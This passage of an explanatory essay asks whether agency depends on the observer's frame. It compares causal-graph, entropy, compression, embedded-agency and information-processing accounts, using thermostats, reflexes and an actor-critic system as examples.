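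The AI researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out an apparently reasonable graph of this system in which only the critic is an agent. That graph implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues say this is false and use their procedure to find the graph's error. If engineers rewarded the actor for picking the action with the *lowest* estimate, the actor would adapt, so it makes decisions too. The correct graph therefore contains two agents with different utilities. A coarser model with fewer variables contains a single agent that does try to influence the reward. So the number of agents depends on how detailed the model is, but the critic-only graph is a mistake.

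Some results also hold in every frame. The thermostat with the coin has an average value of 6 at 20 degrees wherever we draw the boundary, because the average of 8 and 4 is 6. Jiang proves a more substantial result, a guarantee for a standard learning algorithm in which neither the assumptions nor the conclusion depends on where the boundary is. Previous analyses could give different guarantees for two equivalent descriptions of a problem.

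Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, offers another way for goal-directedness to be relative and still objective. When a system pursues a goal, many different starting points lead to the same end, as when a football that could be anywhere in the stadium ends up in the net. The entropy of some part of the world, a measure of how many states it might be in, therefore falls. For example, if a room is equally likely to start at any of 16 temperatures and the heating system always brings it to 20 degrees, its entropy falls from log₂ 16 = 4 bits to zero. The entropy of the room, the boiler and the outdoors together does not fall. The observer chooses only which part to consider, not whether its entropy falls. Taken literally, though, this standard also counts marbles that roll to the bottom of a bowl as goal-directed.

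The comparison with velocity works less well for the other half of a frame, the standards for which goals are "meaningful" and which changes count as "adaptation". Choosing these standards is more like deciding what a word means, whereas choosing a boundary or a set of variables is like choosing whether to measure from the train or the track. An observer who accepts the rock's goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock is using a weaker concept of a goal, not looking at the rock from a different position. This half of the argument therefore supports ambiguity better than relativity. Abel and colleagues expect frame-dependence to remain however agency is defined, but if a definition fixed both standards, only the boundary and the variables could vary.

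### Which frames are reasonable

If some frames can be ruled out as unreasonable, fewer verdicts depend on the choice of frame. Kenton and colleagues give some rules for choosing variables. It must be clear how to measure and intervene on each variable. Its possible values must cover every case without overlapping. The variables must also be logically independent, so that one variable's value never rules out a value of another. A model with separate variables for the temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit breaks the last rule, because neither can change while the other stays fixed.

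We might also require a standard of adaptation to distinguish some systems from others. It is too weak if a rock counts as adapting to rain, because the rock would do the same thing if it never rained, and too strong if a person's whole life counts as one fixed, history-dependent policy, because then nothing could adapt.

With these restrictions, the rock that fell into the pipe is probably not an agent in any reasonable frame, and a person who hears that the cheese has moved and changes direction is probably an agent in every reasonable frame that includes her. Whether the thermostat and the withdrawal reflex count as agents still depends on whether we include the thermostat's designers and the reflex's evolutionary history. This pattern is plausible, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would need a precise definition of a reasonable frame.

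### Real patterns

Dennett takes a middle position between the view that agency exists independently of observers and the view that it depends on the observer. In his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*, he argues that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list. The description may contain errors, as long as it is still sufficiently shorter than the list.

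Suppose we have an hourly record of whether a thermostat had the heating on over a year, and we already know the temperatures. Listing whether it was on in each hour takes 8,760 bits. Now suppose the rule "on below 20 degrees" is right in all but 88 of those hours. Identifying an hour of the year takes 14 bits, so listing the exceptions takes 1,232 bits. If stating the rule takes another 200, the total is 1,432 bits, about a sixth of the original length. This saving exists whether or not anyone notices it. If the rule had matched the record only half the time, there would have been no saving and no real pattern of this kind.

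Dennett treats beliefs and desires as patterns in behaviour. He accepts that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors. On his view, there is always a fact about how well each description works, but there may be no deeper fact about which observer has found the person's real beliefs.

By this standard, whether a strong Go program is an agent has a clear answer, because describing its behavior by its goal is much shorter than describing it by its rule, at least for an observer who can't run a long search. The answer is much less clear for a thermostat, whose goal and rule are about equally short.

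The qualification about the observer's abilities brings back a form of relativity. The informal LessWrong post *relative abstracted agency* builds it into the definition. How much of an agent a target is depends on which strategies work best for a "reasonably efficient" modeller of that target. The strategies range from "terminalizing", which relies most heavily on the target's goals, to "simulating". This replaces the choice of a standard for goals with a question that can have a definite answer, but the answer may change if the modeller gets more computing power.

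### Boundaries from the inside

*Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that the boundary between agent and environment is a problem for the agent as well as for an outside observer. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who acts in the real world. Alexei observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. Emmy has no well-defined channels for input and output, is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her, and is smaller than the world she has to model. Standard theories of rational action describe agents like Alexei, even though every physical agent is in Emmy's position.

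If the world contains a copy of Emmy with the same experiences and program, she might consider herself in control of both copies or only one, depending on where she draws the boundary around herself. This could determine whether she cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against her copy.

Having no boundary at all leads to a stranger problem. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10 and has access to its own source code. It searches for a proof that one option pays more than the other, and acts on any proof it finds. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

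1. If P has a proof, the program finds it and takes the $5.
2. P is then true. The program gets $5, and since it doesn't take the $10, logic counts any statement that begins "if I take the $10" as true.
3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the program can prove this conditional.
4. By Löb's theorem, which also explained why FairBot cooperates with itself, P is provable.

With enough time to search, the program therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. (This version assumes that it looks for a proof of P in particular. If it accepts any proof about what its actions lead to, the result depends on which proof it finds first.) Alexei doesn't have this problem because he treats the game as a function from button presses to results, which gives a result even for buttons he won't press. Drawing a boundary around an agent supplies such a function. The usual way of comparing options depends on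 having a boundary, so the boundary is more than a convenience for observers.

This shows that existing theories assume a single correct boundary, and that the assumption is false, or at best approximate, for anything physical.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* objects to boundaries that come from outside the system. If a system needs an external agent to distinguish it from its surroundings, that agent needs another, and so on without end. A boundary that the system determines for itself would stop the regress. Living cells are a natural example because they build and repair their own membranes, unlike a thermostat, whose casing someone else put there.

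Someone who accepts frames can reply that a boundary may be relative to a choice that nobody has to make. The passenger has a velocity relative to the track even if nobody measures it. *Moderate physical perspectivalism* describes a family of views in physics that make a similar move, often giving consciousness a smaller role and defining perspectives by physical systems that serve as reference frames. Still, the membrane is a good reason to prefer some boundaries to others. It supports treating the animal, rather than its spinal cord, as the candidate for agency, but it provides no comparable boundary for the thermostat.

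### A hierarchy of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reply to Abel and colleagues directly, in a footnote. They object that frame-dependence "makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", so that agency could no longer be an objective feature of a system. They propose to look instead at how a system transforms information, and they distinguish three classes:

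| Class | Output | Their examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I: reactive | R = αI + noise | simple reflexes, on/off thermostats |
| II: fixed rule, with an internal state | R = T(I) + noise | an ideal memristor |
| III: a rule that changes with the system's own activity | R = T_t(I) + noise, where T_t+1 depends on T_t and R | biological neural networks |

I is the input, R is the output, T is the transformation, and α is a factor that may change over time but never because of the input. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltage or current. Kagan and colleagues argue that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but that being in Class III isn't enough. Neither the withdrawal reflex nor the thermostat qualifies.

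They simulated one system from each class to show that an experimenter could tell them apart. They fed each system a regularly varying signal and plotted its output against its input. The thermostat's plot was two fixed lines. The memristor's plot repeated the same loop, because its output depended on its recent past. The third system, a memristor that slowly adjusted its own sensitivity, produced a loop that drifted over time.

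The thermostat doesn't fit Class I very well. Someone who knows a Class I system and allows for noise should be able to work out its input from its output, but "heating on" could mean 18 degrees or 19. Kagan and colleagues also list thresholds among the things that a Class II transformation can apply, and a thermostat applies a threshold. They put "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers normally use that term for on/off control. The thermostat in their simulation switches on and off at regular intervals, whatever its input is. These problems don't affect their verdict that the thermostat isn't an agent, since neither class is sufficient for agency, but they make the boundary between Classes I and II less precise than it looks in the equations.

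A more serious problem is that the line between Class II and Class III, on which the verdicts about agency depend, shifts with how we describe the device. The adaptive memristor has two settings, one for how strongly it amplifies the signal and one for how much it adds to the signal. Both change with the device's recent activity according to fixed equations. If we count the settings as part of the device's internal state, the whole device follows one unchanging rule and belongs in Class II. It belongs in Class III only if we count them as part of the rule. Abel and colleagues say an observer has to make this choice about adaptivity, so the hierarchy includes an unstated frame.

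Kagan and colleagues could answer that the settings belong to the rule because they change much more slowly than the rest of the device. That criterion is reasonable, but applying it requires choosing a timescale. In one test, they used windows of about four seconds to estimate how strongly the device amplified a signal, and saw a clear increase after about 30 to 40 seconds, which an experimenter who stopped after ten seconds would have missed.

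A property can depend on a choice of boundary or timescale and still be something that experiments reveal about the system, so the objection about perspective is weaker than it looks. A better reason to want a notion of agency that doesn't depend on a frame is that some philosophers consider agency a core component of moral status, and it would be odd if an animal mattered morally under one choice of variables but not another. Kagan and colleagues think that moral status requires conscious agency, which a system in Class III may lack.

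### Making frames precise

Abel and colleagues leave the mathematics of frames to later work, but researchers have made some parts of a frame precise for their own purposes. *Causality from the spectrum* (2026), a paper on the foundations of quantum theory, defines an agent minimally, as a grouping of an input and an output. There are many ways to divide a quantum system's space of possible states into parts, and each division determines which inputs and outputs there are, and therefore which agents. The paper varies the division and redefines the agents accordingly. This makes the choice of boundary exact, but these agents need no goals or ability to adapt, so the definition covers only a small part of what Abel and colleagues mean by a frame.

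*A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026) focuses on the different speeds at which an organism's parts wear out and have to be replaced. It distinguishes four conditions: an organism regenerates the parts that keep it going; it tends to keep itself viable; it adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what will happen; and it can rebuild the standards that determine what counts as viable for it. The paper uses the term "agency" only for the third condition. A thermostat that someone else has to repair fails the first condition, and so does a withdrawal reflex considered apart from the body that maintains it.

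The aim is to replace a yes-or-no question with falsifiable claims about a specific timescale, such as "this reflex doesn't adapt within a minute".
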